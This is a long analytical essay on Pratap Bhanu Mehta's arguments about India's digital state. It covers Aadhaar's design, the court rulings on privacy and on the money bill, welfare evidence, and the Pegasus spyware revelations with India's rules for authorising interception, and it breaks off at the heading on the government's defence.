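# Pratap Bhanu Mehta on surveillance, the digital state and data power in India

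## Who Mehta is and what India's digital state consists of

Pratap Bhanu Mehta is an Indian political theorist and newspaper columnist. He argues that digital tools make citizens visible to the state while the state grows harder for citizens to see and hold to account. He has made this argument about Aadhaar, the 12-digit identity number that India links to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. He made it again in 2021 after press revelations about Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator access to a phone's contents. He returned to it in 2026 when he wrote about artificial intelligence.

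Mehta studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and earned a doctorate in politics at Princeton. He wrote *The Burden of Democracy* (2003) and co-edited a standard handbook on the Indian constitution. He has also advised the state whose powers he criticises. *Professor Pratap Mehta*, a page from St John's College, Oxford, lists him as convenor of the prime minister's Knowledge Commission from 2005 to 2007 and a former member of the National Security Advisory Board.

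He ran the Centre for Policy Research, a Delhi think tank, until June 2017 and became vice-chancellor of the private Ashoka University on 1 July, according to Infosys Prize's *Dr. Pratap Bhanu Mehta*. He was still vice-chancellor when he wrote about the Supreme Court's Aadhaar judgment, in a column that The Beacon dates to 28 September 2018. He stepped down in 2019, according to Newslaundry's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta resigns as professor at Ashoka University* (2021), and resigned his professorship in March 2021. In his resignation letter, reproduced in full in The Wire's *My Association With Ashoka Considered a Political Liability*, he said he was leaving because his public writing was thought to carry risks for the university. He is now a visiting professor at Princeton and remains contributing editor of The Indian Express, a national daily, the title used for him in his February column, *As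 we contemplate possibilities of AI, it is wreaking enduring transformations* (Mehta, 2026).

Readers have to gather Mehta's views on the digital state from columns of about a thousand words, written in response to events. A finance bill prompted the 2017 column, and a judgment prompted the 2018 one. He also writes about many other subjects. QOSHE's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta*, an aggregator's list of his recent work, includes pieces on Adam Smith, Alasdair MacIntyre, the Epstein files and Indian foreign policy. The 2017 column gives no statistics, does not define surveillance, and moves from tax raids to Aadhaar to the courts in a few paragraphs, so anyone who wants a theory from it has to supply some of the steps.

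### The central claim

Mehta (2017) opened his column of 8 February, *Big Brother is winning*, by claiming that India was passing laws and adopting technologies "to render citizens transparent to the state" in a way that "makes the state less transparent to us". Totalitarian governments often do this against their citizens' wishes, but Mehta thought Indian citizens were asking for it because they wanted security, convenience and punishment for the corrupt. Dialogue India has reposted the column in full.

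His first example, the finance bill of 2017, did not involve a database. It changed the law on tax raids so that officers no longer had to tell the taxpayer, or even the appellate tribunal, why they had "reason to believe" a search was justified. Mehta conceded that the change might protect informants, and that a more centralised process for issuing notices might make raids less random. He still found it chilling. Officers could examine a taxpayer's books without having to explain why to anyone with the power to overrule them.

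The example helps explain why a theorist of democracy would treat privacy as more than a matter of personal secrets. Mehta called the reassurance that honest people with nothing to hide have little to lose the ruse of an authoritarian state, and answered that his own lack of fear "cannot be an excuse for exempting state action from scrutiny". Democratic control requires that citizens can find out what officials do, object to it and vote them out. If the executive (ministers, officials, police and intelligence agencies) learns more about every voter, journalist and opponent while having to explain less about itself, it gains power to reward and punish them and they become less able to resist, even if no official ever reads an embarrassing message.

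Mehta's column only sketches this reasoning. A few months later, the lawyer Menaka Guruswamy (2017) made one link in it explicit in *Giving Life Back to Liberty in India*, arguing that as surveillance increases, people without a right to privacy lose the ability to dissent. Mehta put more weight on the institutions that ought to restrain the executive. He complained that political parties did not contest issues of privacy and liberty and that the courts kept postponing the cases. He also rejected the popular view that the Indian state is unaccountable because it has too little power.

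Ajay Bhushan Pandey (2018), then head of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that runs Aadhaar, responded to a New York Times report that had raised the "Big Brother" charge. He pointed out that Americans need a Social Security number for food stamps and bank accounts, yet nobody concludes that the United States is a surveillance state. If American safeguards explain the difference, he argued, India also has a strong legislature, an independent judiciary and a free press. Pandey and Mehta thus agree that such institutions are what keep an identity system harmless, but Pandey assumed that India's were working, while Mehta had complained a year earlier that they were not.

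### How Aadhaar works

The government began the project in 2009 because people were using forged or duplicate papers to draw benefits meant for others. According to PRS Legislative Research, a body that explains parliament's work to legislators and the public, a resident enrols by giving UIDAI a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises, along with a name, date of birth, gender and address. UIDAI checks the biometrics against those it already holds, to catch anyone enrolling twice, and issues a number. It stores the number, biometrics and personal details in one database, the Central Identities Data Repository.

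Authentication confirms that a number belongs to the person presenting it. A ration shop or bank sends the number to the central database with a fingerprint, an iris or face scan, or a one-time code from the customer's phone, and the database replies yes or no. In a fuller version called e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), the reply also includes the person's name, address and photograph, so the bank doesn't have to collect paper documents.

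Each check leaves a record with UIDAI. When Mehta wrote in 2017, the rules let UIDAI keep these records for six months and archive them for five more years. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited retention to six months. The London-based campaign group Privacy International, in its *Initial analysis of Indian Supreme Court decision on Aadhaar*, compares such a log to a map of a person's life, since it could eventually cover every bank account, clinic visit and benefit payment. The court's majority thought the danger slight and held that Aadhaar's design does not tend to create a surveillance state.

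Linking is the step that matters most for Mehta's argument. An office links Aadhaar to its own files by adding the number to each person's entry. Anyone who holds two lists containing the number can then join them. Welfare departments began asking for the number for cooking-gas subsidies and free school meals. In 2017 parliament required it for tax returns and for the Permanent Account Number, India's taxpayer number. Officials then told phone companies and banks to collect it from their customers, but the Supreme Court struck down both orders in 2018.

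The Aadhaar Act of 2016 protects the central database by forbidding UIDAI to share identity information or authentication records, with exceptions for court orders and national security. Padmanabhan and Khosla (2017), in *Aadhaar After Privacy*, pointed out that a snoop could instead go to government offices, ration shops and service centres, which also hold records of who received what. Staff there have little training in keeping these records confidential, and every leak up to then had come from places like these.

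They found a second weakness in UIDAI's double role. It keeps the data and earns fees when private bodies authenticate people, but it also decides what to do about a breach, so it has little reason to report one. This is a concrete example of what Mehta describes, a public body that knows a great deal about citizens and has a motive to tell them little about itself, though his column does not make this point about UIDAI's double role.

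In the weeks before his column appeared, Aadhaar already covered about 1.11 billion of India's 1.25 billion people. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Dashboard* (2026) shows that about 1.45 billion identities had been created by May 2026. There are fewer current holders, about 1.34 billion according to Digital India, the government's technology programme; deaths presumably account for much of the gap. UIDAI's *Authentication Dashboard* (2026) gives a running total of about 178 billion authentications, or more than 130 for every current holder.

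The number of daily Aadhaar checks is rising quickly. Official figures in PIB's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025) work out to 77 million a day. Business Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026) reported that in September 2026 UIDAI's chairman, Neelkantha Mishra, spoke of about 100 million a day and said the authority was preparing for 250 to 300 million.

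UIDAI's new phone app also lets Aadhaar holders lock their biometrics and look up their authentication history, according to The Pioneer's *Aadhaar App crosses 3.1 crore downloads in 5 months of launch* (2026). This counts against the bleakest reading of Mehta, because a citizen can now see that an agency checked her identity on a given day. But in 2017 Mehta wanted people to be able to know which agency or vendor shares what information with whom, which a list of identity checks does not show.

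### What India built around Aadhaar

Indian officials describe Aadhaar as one layer of the country's digital public infrastructure, meaning the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and firms build services. As with roads, the state builds or sponsors the common parts once, and a ministry or start-up can then use them without building its own.

Payments came to depend on Aadhaar in two ways. The government can send a benefit to an Aadhaar number, and a routing system finds the bank account the recipient has linked to it. In villages without a bank branch, a shopkeeper acting as the bank's agent can pay out cash after a fingerprint check. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks, requires no Aadhaar check for a payment, but e-KYC made it cheap to open the bank accounts and phone connections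 that UPI needs.

India's digital state includes systems for sharing data. DigiLocker, a government service, holds digital copies of documents such as driving licences and school certificates, and uses Aadhaar to confirm whose they are. Account aggregators, which are companies licensed by the central bank, transfer a customer's financial records between institutions, such as from her bank to a lender, once she consents. They are not allowed to read or keep the records. In 2017 Mehta complained that India had no clear and transparent system of consent. The account aggregator system partly provides one for financial records, but it does not govern what a ministry does with files it already holds.

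Mishra attributes the growth to convenience and trust. At the fintech conference where he gave his figures, he said Aadhaar lets strangers establish trust at a distance and at very low cost, and phone companies and investors now rely on it as well as welfare offices. The economist Reetika Khera (2019) is more critical. In her account, the project's purpose kept changing, from a welfare measure to a route to bank accounts, then an aid against terrorism and tax evasion, and finally a big-data opportunity. Critics call this mission creep, the spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond the one that justified it.

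Both accounts fit the numbers. Many people plainly find Aadhaar useful, and its growing number of uses gives officials more lists that share a key. Construction World, a trade magazine, reports that more than 3,100 benefit schemes and 360 public services use it. State governments are adding more. In November 2026, Delhi formally approved its use for a "unified" platform of citizen data, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform* (2026).

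### The right to privacy

When Mehta's 2017 column came out, it was unclear whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy. The government's chief lawyer told the Supreme Court that they had none. Guruswamy explains that the court had contradicted itself. Large benches had denied the right before the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government suspended constitutional democracy, and smaller benches had recognised it afterwards, case by case. In August 2015 three judges hearing the challenges to Aadhaar asked for a larger bench to settle the matter. That bench had still not sat eighteen months later, when Mehta accused the courts of using delay to avoid the question of privacy.

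The Supreme Court ruled on 24 August 2017 in the case known as Puttaswamy, after the retired judge who brought it. Mainstream Weekly reports that the nine judges were unanimous and that Justice D. Y. Chandrachud wrote the leading opinion. The court held that privacy is a fundamental right, which it drew chiefly from Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. A passage from the judgment quoted in Down To Earth describes an age of "ubiquitous dataveillance" and warns that both states and private bodies threaten privacy when they search and combine large sets of data.

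The right has limits, and Chandrachud's opinion set a test for any state intrusion:

- **A law.** Officials cannot intrude on their own authority. This was awkward for Aadhaar, which had enrolled people for years before parliament passed the 2016 Act.
- **A legitimate aim.** The opinion accepted that the state may act to keep scarce public money from impostors, which had been the main justification for Aadhaar from the start.
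- **Proportionality.** The means must be in proportion to the aim. When the court applied the test in 2018, it asked whether the measure actually served its purpose, whether a less intrusive one would work as well, and whether the harm to the individual outweighed the benefit.

Padmanabhan and Khosla note that another of the nine, Justice Chelameswar, wanted a stricter standard for some privacy claims, requiring a "compelling" state interest and a law no broader than necessary. They thought Aadhaar was a strong candidate for this standard because people had no choice about giving up their biometrics.

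In 2018 the Supreme Court applied the test to orders linking Aadhaar to other services. It struck down the phone order because no law authorised it and the bank rule because it was disproportionate, but upheld the tax requirement. Proportionality leaves judges the most room to disagree because it depends on facts such as how much fraud a system prevents and what else might prevent it. Chandrachud applied his own test to Aadhaar and dissented, reaching the opposite conclusion from the majority.

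Puttaswamy was a better result than Mehta had led his readers to expect. Six months earlier, he had written that judges who took offence at jokes about lawyers were unlikely to be great defenders of liberty. But a court can apply the test only to an intrusion that somebody brings before it. Everyone with a mobile phone heard about the order to link it to Aadhaar, whereas people whose phones were infected with Pegasus would normally not find out.

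## Aadhaar: from cautious support to criticism

Mehta at first supported Aadhaar, with conditions. In *Big Brother is winning* he sorted the original debate into three camps. Sceptics saw the project largely as a tool of surveillance and commercial profit. Zealots thought it would energise the economy and were willing to cut corners on privacy. Moderates, among whom Mehta counted himself, thought that with strong safeguards it could give people a portable identity and deliver some benefits. By February 2017 he thought the moderate position was becoming untenable, because it rested on the hope that governments would pass laws to match the technology, and governments of all parties had more or less given up trying.

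He named one of the sceptics, the legal researcher Usha Ramanathan, and admitted of them all, "We should have taken them more seriously." Her warnings dated back to at least 2011, when she was a main voice in *Big Brother's Snooping*, a feature in The Telegraph that discussed Aadhaar alongside the National Intelligence Grid, a project to let security agencies search many databases at once. Other early supporters were also having second thoughts. In the 2018 column *The subversion of Aadhaar*, Sharma recalled that many people had backed the scheme because it would help ordinary Indians demand services and cut out middlemen. He thought the government had since over-reached massively.

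### Four missing safeguards

Mehta left data security and misidentification to the experts, but argued that four problems would remain even if they fixed every technical fault. India had no clear system of consent. Citizens could not find out which agency or vendor shared what information with whom. There was no meaningful privacy protection, since parliament had passed no data protection act and the Supreme Court had yet to rule on the right to privacy. And people had less and less assurance about what they could do if the state decided to "mess with" their identity.

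He mentioned each of these only briefly, and the last is easy to underrate. If an official deactivates someone's Aadhaar number, by mistake or out of malice, every benefit tied to it may stop at once. The 2016 Act allowed only UIDAI to bring a complaint about an offence to court, so victims of data misuse had to rely on the authority that might be at fault.

In the same column, Mehta wrote that the state was mobilising citizens' wishes, not overriding them, and also complained of "force-feeding digitisation". These claims seem to conflict, but both could be true if voters like the general idea of catching tax cheats and skipping queues, but individually find at the ration shop that they cannot refuse. Mehta did not make this argument, and he cited no survey to show that voters approved.

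### The money bill

Mehta called the way the Aadhaar Act became law "a perfect metaphor" for the whole system. The government introduced it as a money bill, a bill on taxing or spending that India's upper house can delay but not block. According to a news agency report in OrissaPOST, *Supreme Court to constitute seven-judge bench* (2023), the government lacked a majority in the upper house and had apparently chosen this procedure to get round it. In March 2016 the upper house proposed five amendments, all of which the lower house rejected the same day. One would have given people a right to leave the scheme, and another would have deleted the clause that opened Aadhaar to private companies. Both concerned the kind of safeguard Mehta found missing a year later.

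Under Article 110 of the constitution, a money bill may contain only provisions on listed financial matters and whatever is incidental to them. Patel and Luthra, in *Money bill or constitutional shortcut?*, call "only" the most important word in the article. The Aadhaar Act governs benefits paid from the central treasury, so the government could say it was about spending, but it also created a national identity authority and set rules for biometric data. When the opposition politician Jairam Ramesh challenged the procedure in 2016, the government's chief lawyer argued that judges could not review the Speaker's certificate that the bill was a money bill, according to Legally India's *SC hears the Aadhaar #NotAMoneyBill Challenge*.

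In 2018 the Supreme Court's majority upheld the procedure, as The Hindu's *Aadhaar gets thumbs up from Supreme Court* (2018) reported. Justice Chandrachud, dissenting, called it a fraud on the constitution, and Mehta thought he was "spot on". Mehta blamed both main parties. A Congress-led government had run Aadhaar for years without a law, and a BJP-led one had then passed a law by means he considered patently unconstitutional.

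The dispute is still open. In Rojer Mathew (2019), a different bench doubted the majority's reasoning and asked for seven judges to settle the point. When the Supreme Court of India (2021) refused to reconsider the Aadhaar judgment, Chandrachud dissented again. A government lawyer quoted in LiveLaw's *PMLA Review Hearing* (2025) said the question was still before the seven-judge bench. Governments still use the money bill procedure. Patel and Luthra report that in 2026 the government used it to get a bill enlarging the Supreme Court through parliament.

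### What Mehta made of the 2018 judgment

On 26 September 2018, five judges upheld the Aadhaar Act by four to one. The state could still require the number for welfare benefits and tax returns, but schools, banks and phone companies could not. The judges also changed three sections of the Act, as Firstpost's *Aadhaar verdict updates* (2018) reported that day. They struck down the part of section 57 that let private companies use Aadhaar authentication, narrowed the national security exception in section 33(2), and held that individuals as well as UIDAI should be able to complain of offences under section 47. The last change partly provided the remedy Mehta had found missing.

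Two days later, in *Verdict as first word*, Mehta (2018) welcomed the check on what he called the mindless application of Aadhaar. But he criticised the majority for being "quite cavalier" in accepting the state's claims that Aadhaar was safe, could not be used for surveillance and had error rates too low to worry about. He also found no consistent principle for why the state could link some services to Aadhaar and not others.

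The surveillance finding shows what he meant. According to *Aadhaar*, BloombergQuint's summary of the order, the majority thought it very difficult to build a profile of someone from the biometrics and personal details in the central database. That may well be right, but a profile would more likely come from joining the lists that tax offices, ration shops and welfare departments hold. ThePrint's *In Aadhaar, Supreme Court did not probe if it is a tool* likewise accused the majority of avoiding the hard question. *Questions of Fact* (2018), from the French foreign policy institute Ifri, offers a more charitable explanation. Public interest cases in India can start in the higher courts, whose judges must then decide contested facts without a trial court's tools. In this case the majority relied heavily on a presentation by UIDAI's own chief executive.

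Mehta called Chandrachud's dissent brilliant but criticised it on two grounds. One was that it played down the indignities and errors of the older identity papers. Chandrachud had asked whether the state could deliver services in a less intrusive way, and a judge can answer that only by comparing Aadhaar with what came before it. A ration card reveals less about its holder than a fingerprint check does, but that does not help a migrant worker who cannot get one.

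Mehta's other objection was to Chandrachud's argument that citizens should be able to choose how they identify themselves to the state, and that nobody should have to reduce her many identities to one number. Mehta found the idea "wonderfully enchanting" but feared that its implications went too far.

### Tax numbers and the phone company's offer

Two examples in the column show how Aadhaar could return to places from which the judges had just removed it.

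The judges had barred banks from insisting on Aadhaar but let the government insist on linking it to taxpayer numbers, which banks routinely ask customers for. The tax department therefore has a list matching Aadhaar numbers to taxpayer numbers, and the bank has one matching taxpayer numbers to accounts. Anyone with both lists can match Aadhaar numbers to accounts without any customer giving the bank her Aadhaar number. The link adds little to the power of tax officials, who could already trace accounts through taxpayer numbers. It matters more when another department, which knows people only by their Aadhaar numbers, wants to see their finances. Mehta complained that nobody had said who could use the link or for what.

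Mehta imagined a phone company that lets customers identify themselves with either Aadhaar or six other documents, and leaves the risks and the decision to them. If Aadhaar was wrong because it was compulsory, it is hard to say what is wrong with this offer. A government could even cite choice to defend a law that let private companies use Aadhaar again. One reply is that requiring six documents penalises people who refuse Aadhaar, and that a fair choice needs an alternative that is about as easy. But that is a demand for regulation, which the principle of choice alone does not imply.

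Mehta was also unsure what people would choose if the choice were fair. He thought Indians were very willing to surrender their privacy, and that the new technologies made people legible to the state through their own choices. He therefore predicted that the state would try to "achieve by choice what it could not achieve through coercion".

### Testing the prediction

Other critics also expected Aadhaar to return. In *Message from a verdict*, published the same day, Gupta (2018) warned that the government might revive private use and linking to phones and bank accounts. The Wire predicted a short reprieve, because the judges had objected mainly to the lack of a law and parliament could pass one. Mehta also expected the new law to offer Aadhaar as an option.

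Parliament passed an amendment in July 2019, replacing an emergency decree issued that March. It let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar as one of several ways for customers to prove who they are, as long as customers volunteered it and the companies did not turn them away for lacking it. This is very close to the imaginary phone company Mehta had described less than a year earlier. The amendment also added real protections by removing section 57, allowing individuals to file complaints, introducing civil penalties and letting people enrolled as children leave the scheme on turning 18.

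The range of permitted users widened again in January 2025, when the electronics and information technology ministry's (MeitY) *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) announced that private companies could apply to use Aadhaar authentication in fields such as e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health. A company applies to a ministry, UIDAI examines the application, and the electronics ministry decides. Use is again voluntary for the customer, but one accepted purpose, "promoting ease of living", could cover almost any business. The law firm Khaitan & Co, in Mondaq's *Aadhaar authentication for private entities*, called the approval criteria ambiguous and wondered how the rules would fit with the Supreme Court's concerns about private access.

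The prediction has held up well for private services, but it was too subtle for welfare, where the state did not need to replace coercion. The 2018 judgment left the state free to demand Aadhaar for subsidies, and cooking gas shows how far such a demand can spread. According to News On AIR (2026), the petroleum ministry said in March 2026 that poor households on its subsidised scheme needed a biometric check once a year to receive the subsidy on their eighth and ninth refills, and that nobody's supply was at risk. Moneylife's *Aadhaar eKYC for LPG* described a widening gap between the law and what gas distributors were asking of customers. By August, Business Today's *LPG e-KYC deadline August 16* (2026) called the check mandatory. From 1 October, the government required biometric authentication for subsidised refills. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes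 India’s digital ID mandatory*, treated this rule as the end of a voluntary Aadhaar in practice.

Some recent changes make choice safer. The Marathi newspaper Pudhari reports that UIDAI is extending paperless checks through its app to hotels, hospitals and gig work. A hotel guest no longer has to leave a photocopy of her card at the front desk, and because the checks work offline, they need not add an entry to UIDAI's central log. Mehta's prediction hardly allows for an option that is both more convenient and more private than the paper it replaces.

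### The defenders' case

Nandan Nilekani, the software entrepreneur who was UIDAI's first chairman, read the judgment as a vindication. In *The Aadhaar verdict will help us leapfrog to a more equitable society*, Nilekani (2018) pointed out that even Chandrachud accepted the state's aim as legitimate. He argued that UIDAI collects very little about a person and that its logs do not record why anyone asked for an identity check. For instance, it sees that a hospital confirmed a patient's identity, but not what the patient came for. Nilekani agreed with Mehta on the need for a data protection law, which he said he had been asking the government for since 2010.

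UIDAI's chief executive had set out the design more fully that April in *Aadhaar Can't Turn India into a "Big Brother"* (Pandey, 2018). He described three principles: collect minimal data, keep databases separate, and let each body know only what it needs, which he called "optimal ignorance". UIDAI does not ask about religion, caste or income. He said critics should specify whether they objected to biometrics or to a common number that could link databases.

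In his columns, Mehta objected mostly to the linking of databases and the lack of rules on it. Collecting minimal data protects the central database but not the files that departments already hold. Separate databases stay separate only while the law, or a lack of interest, stops officials from joining them.

Pandey's comparison with the American Social Security number also supports the case against Aadhaar. By his account, the United States created the number in 1935 for pensions, then extended it to all federal programmes, income tax, driving licences and state welfare. This is a clear case of mission creep, which Mehta, following Chandrachud, thought was built into the logic of Aadhaar.

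Pandey was least convincing on the 210 government websites that had published welfare recipients' names, bank account numbers and Aadhaar numbers. He denied that this was a leak and said it was meant to be transparent to taxpayers. In Mehta's terms, this was transparency in the wrong direction, because it exposed the people who received public money and revealed little about the officials who distributed it.

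### Does Aadhaar help the poor?

Ashoak Upadhyay, writing in The Beacon, also criticised Mehta from the other side, accusing him of casting a "liberal vote" for the majority and accepting an indefensible welfare justification. Upadhyay argued that the judgment protected middle-class users of banks and phones while requiring the poor to give up their privacy to get food. He also doubted that Aadhaar could be one option among several, because companies want it too much. Digital lenders had petitioned the Supreme Court in January 2018 to keep it, and within about three weeks of the judgment banks were asking the central bank to let them continue using it.

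Part of Upadhyay's criticism is mistaken. Mehta offered the phone company example as a warning, and he wrote that the question of the poor would probably remain open, with both sides claiming to speak for them without knowing what would help. But Upadhyay is right that Mehta wrote little about the unequal result. The column has a long passage on the customer who might volunteer her number and hardly mentions the ration-card holder who still had no choice.

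The question was also less open than Mehta suggested, because good evidence already existed. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) had studied biometric smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, which the state used to pay public works wages and pensions through village agents who checked fingerprints. They persuaded the government to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received the system. After two years, with only about half of payments converted, workers were getting their wages faster. Households' earnings from the works programme had risen by about 24%, and the share of money lost before reaching them had fallen by about 41%. They found no sign that people had lost access.

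However, these cards were the state's own, not Aadhaar. The government also changed who delivered the money and did not require a fingerprint match for every payment. So the trial shows that a biometric payment system can help the poor, but not that making biometrics compulsory helps them.

The same economists tested mandatory Aadhaar checks at ration shops in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) reported a randomised rollout across 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Requiring the checks did not reduce leakage. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household and cut benefits by 10% for households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number.

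Khera attributes the first result to the way shopkeepers mostly cheat, which is by handing over less grain than they record. A fingerprint proves who came to the shop, but not how much grain they received. In mid-2017 Jharkhand also used the electronic records to reduce deliveries to shops that should have had grain left over. Leakage then fell sharply, but households also received less food, because some dealers passed the cuts on to customers.

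The Jharkhand findings also weaken Nilekani's best-known argument for keeping the system. He cited the majority's figure of about 0.2% for exclusion and said it was better to reduce that to zero than to jeopardise the other 99.8%. Even 0.2% of 1.2 billion people would be 2.4 million. The figure also came from UIDAI itself, not from an independent survey of people who had gone without rations. Losses can be this small on average and still be heavy in one group, such as the unlinked households in Jharkhand.

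Officials have started to offer more alternatives when an Aadhaar check fails. Business Standard's *UIDAI announces 5 initiatives to make Aadhaar services more accessible* (2026) lists face authentication for the ration system, which may help labourers whose fingerprints have worn away. In October 2026 the social justice ministry issued rules that let people without Aadhaar keep receiving benefits by showing other documents, according to the Hindi daily Amar Ujala. The Andhra Pradesh trial suggests that this flexibility matters, provided the clerk knows the rule and follows it.

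## Pegasus: surveillance without accountability

Pegasus can install itself on a phone without the owner tapping a link. On 18 July 2021 a group of 17 news organisations began publishing stories based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that clients of NSO Group had apparently picked out. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to governments.

### Who was on the list

DW's *Pegasus spyware reports rock Indian democracy* (2021) reported that more than 300 Indian phone numbers were on the list. An essay in The Wire put the figure at more than 1,000; the lower figure seems to include only numbers whose owners reporters had confirmed. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Pegasus Spyware Probe*, the people listed included the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, the campaign strategist Prashant Kishor and the information technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, who was about to defend the government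 in parliament. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counted more than 40 journalists on the list.

Only a forensic test can show that anyone hacked a phone, since a listing shows only that some client took an interest in it. Amnesty International's Security Lab had tested 67 phones from around the world by then and found traces of Pegasus on 37, Global Voices reported. Two of the infected phones belonged to the founding editors of The Wire. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reviewed and approved Amnesty's methods. The 67 phones were not a random sample, so nobody can use the result to estimate how many of the listed Indians had spyware on their phones.

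The journalist Sushant Singh wrote in *Pegasus*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that his number first appeared in the leaked data in July 2018, when he was a deputy editor at The Indian Express. Amnesty checked his phone three years later and found that Pegasus had been active on it within the previous few days.

### Mehta's column

Mehta responded in The Indian Express on 21 July. Simeon reposted the first two paragraphs of Mehta's article in *What the Pegasus scandal means for Indian democracy*. The IAS Hub's *The shadow of Pegasus* (2021), an unsigned summary for civil service exam candidates, gives the rest in note form, so the later points are probably his but the wording may not be.

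Mehta began by defining privacy as a space where our thoughts and being "are not the instrument of someone else's purposes", rather than as "the wish to hide". He called it essential to dignity and agency, and concluded that surveillance "needs to be treated as a moral affront".

Mehta's 2021 argument goes further than his 2017 answer to people who say they have nothing to hide, because it concerns the person being watched and not only scrutiny of officials. If an official reads a reporter's messages to find out who is talking to her, but learns nothing and never acts on them, she has lost nothing she could point to. On Mehta's account, he has still wronged her by using her private conversations for his own ends. This resembles Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, though Mehta does not mention Kant in this passage.

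Taken literally, the argument is too broad. A detective who reads a kidnapper's messages to find the victim also uses them for someone else's purposes, and few people would call that an affront. Mehta's opening complaint was about "widespread and unaccountable" surveillance, which suggests that he would accept narrow surveillance that is answerable to someone, but he does not say in this passage what the limits should be. The test from the 2017 privacy ruling could set them by treating every intrusion as a wrong unless the state can justify it.

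Mehta argued that Pegasus is worse than a wiretap because it opens up "the entire digital imprint of your life" and leaves "everyone who is in contact with" the phone's owner helpless. A phone holds other people's secrets as well as its owner's. Encrypted messaging does not protect them, because the spyware reads messages on the phone after the app has decoded them. A source who took every precaution could still be identified through a journalist's phone.

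The list included a former Supreme Court employee and members of her family. She had accused Ranjan Gogoi, then chief justice, of sexual harassment, and Scroll reported that their numbers were selected days later. Mehta thought the court had already handled her complaint in "an extraordinarily sordid way". He argued that if people now suspected spyware had played a part, they would think the court's proceedings might be open to secret influence as well as error. He said this was "a serious charge and should not be made lightly", so he wanted the suspicion removed as emphatically as possible.

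In The IAS Hub's summary, the same argument applies to the Election Commission and to politicians, including those on the government's own side. Election commissioner Ashok Lavasa appeared on the list weeks after he found that the prime minister had broken the campaign code. Even if no one is reading his messages, an election commissioner who thinks someone may be has a reason to be careful about his next ruling.

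Mehta's argument relies heavily on suspicion, but it withstands the objection that anyone can create suspicion, as ministers accused their opponents of doing. The people on the list could not find out who had put them there, while the government could check its own purchases and orders. The government therefore has a duty to answer a reasonable suspicion, though not every rumour.

### Foreign spyware and a weak state

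According to The IAS Hub, Mehta also thought the affair reflected badly on India's capability as a state, because a country that depends on private foreign contractors to spy probably cannot protect itself from them. The summary names Israel and Britain, more than China, as sellers of such tools. Sharma's petition to the Supreme Court, described below, contains nearly the same sentence, so the summary and the petition probably both took it from the column.

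Others independently made the point about vendors. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted that the Canadian firm Sandvine had supplied censorship technology to Belarus and Egypt, and that the French firm Nexa had sold internet surveillance equipment to Libya and Egypt. In *What Pegasus says about Cyber Power and our National Security*, the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school, treated Pegasus as a reminder of how exposed India was to hostile information operations.

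Buying spyware abroad is weak evidence by itself that a state lacks capacity, since Germany's federal police also bought Pegasus. Being unable to detect or stop such a tool is better evidence. A writer in ThePrint considered offensive cyber tools necessary but wanted India to gradually stop relying on foreign ones and to require a regulator's permission for each purchase and use.

India still relies on foreign suppliers. In November 2026, Mithun MK reported in *Can the Indian gov crack your phone?* that the National Investigation Agency had bought a three-year licence for software from the Israeli firm Cellebrite for about 50 million rupees. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, had found a letter recording that the home minister had approved an exemption from the rule favouring Indian suppliers. Cellebrite's tool copies data from a phone that police have already seized,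 so the owner at least knows that police have the phone. But India has no dedicated law on how police may extract, keep and handle the data.

### How officials authorise interception

An Indian agency that wants to listen to someone's calls needs an interception order from the executive, not a judge. The home secretary of the central or a state government, a career civil servant, normally signs it. The power to intercept calls came from the Telegraph Act of 1885, and the power to intercept data comes from section 69 of the Information Technology Act of 2000. New telecom rules in December 2024 replaced the old procedure for calls but left the decision with officials.

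A review committee of three senior officials then checks whether the orders comply with the law. For the central government, these are the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. They must meet at least once every two months. In 2018 a government-appointed committee on data protection under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna estimated that these officials had 15,000 to 18,000 orders to review at each meeting. An eight-hour meeting would leave them less than two seconds for each order.

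All three reviewers belong to the executive whose orders they review. Business Standard's July 2021 editorial *Illegal surveillance* complained that nobody outside the home ministry knows how many requests officials make or whom they target. The Lowy Institute pointed out that Parliament has little or no power over the intelligence agencies. American police, by contrast, must first persuade a judge that a wiretap is necessary.

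These powers were misused long before spyware existed. ThePrint recounts, from a retired police chief's record, that in 1963 the Intelligence Bureau told police in Gujarat to tap the phones of the Swatantra Party, a centre-right opposition group. The state's chief minister objected, and the home minister in Delhi replied that people "who habitually opposed the policies of the government" had to be watched. The chief minister could object because the tap needed his police. A conventional wiretap also usually needs a phone company, which sees the order, but the operator of Pegasus needs neither the company nor the state's police.

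### Is hacking a phone interception?

Critics argue that even a properly signed order could not authorise Pegasus. The India Forum's *Why the Pegasus Snooping is a Hacking of India’s Democracy* (2022) argues that no Indian law permits the state to hack phones and that section 66 of the Information Technology Act makes hacking a crime. The India Forum's *The Pegasus Case Must be Used to Press for Change* (2021) also argues that spyware goes beyond the power to intercept.

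The government could reply by pointing to the wording of the law. Section 69 covers information "stored in any computer resource" as well as information in transit, and the rules under it define interception as acquiring contents by "any means". A judge could read that to include copying messages off a phone. The wording is harder to apply to everything Pegasus does. The spyware can switch on a microphone and record a conversation in the room, which nobody had sent or stored until the spyware captured it. It also alters the phone, which a wiretap does not. The Supreme Court has not yet decided the point, which Supreme Court Observer lists among the key issues in the case.

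### The government's defence

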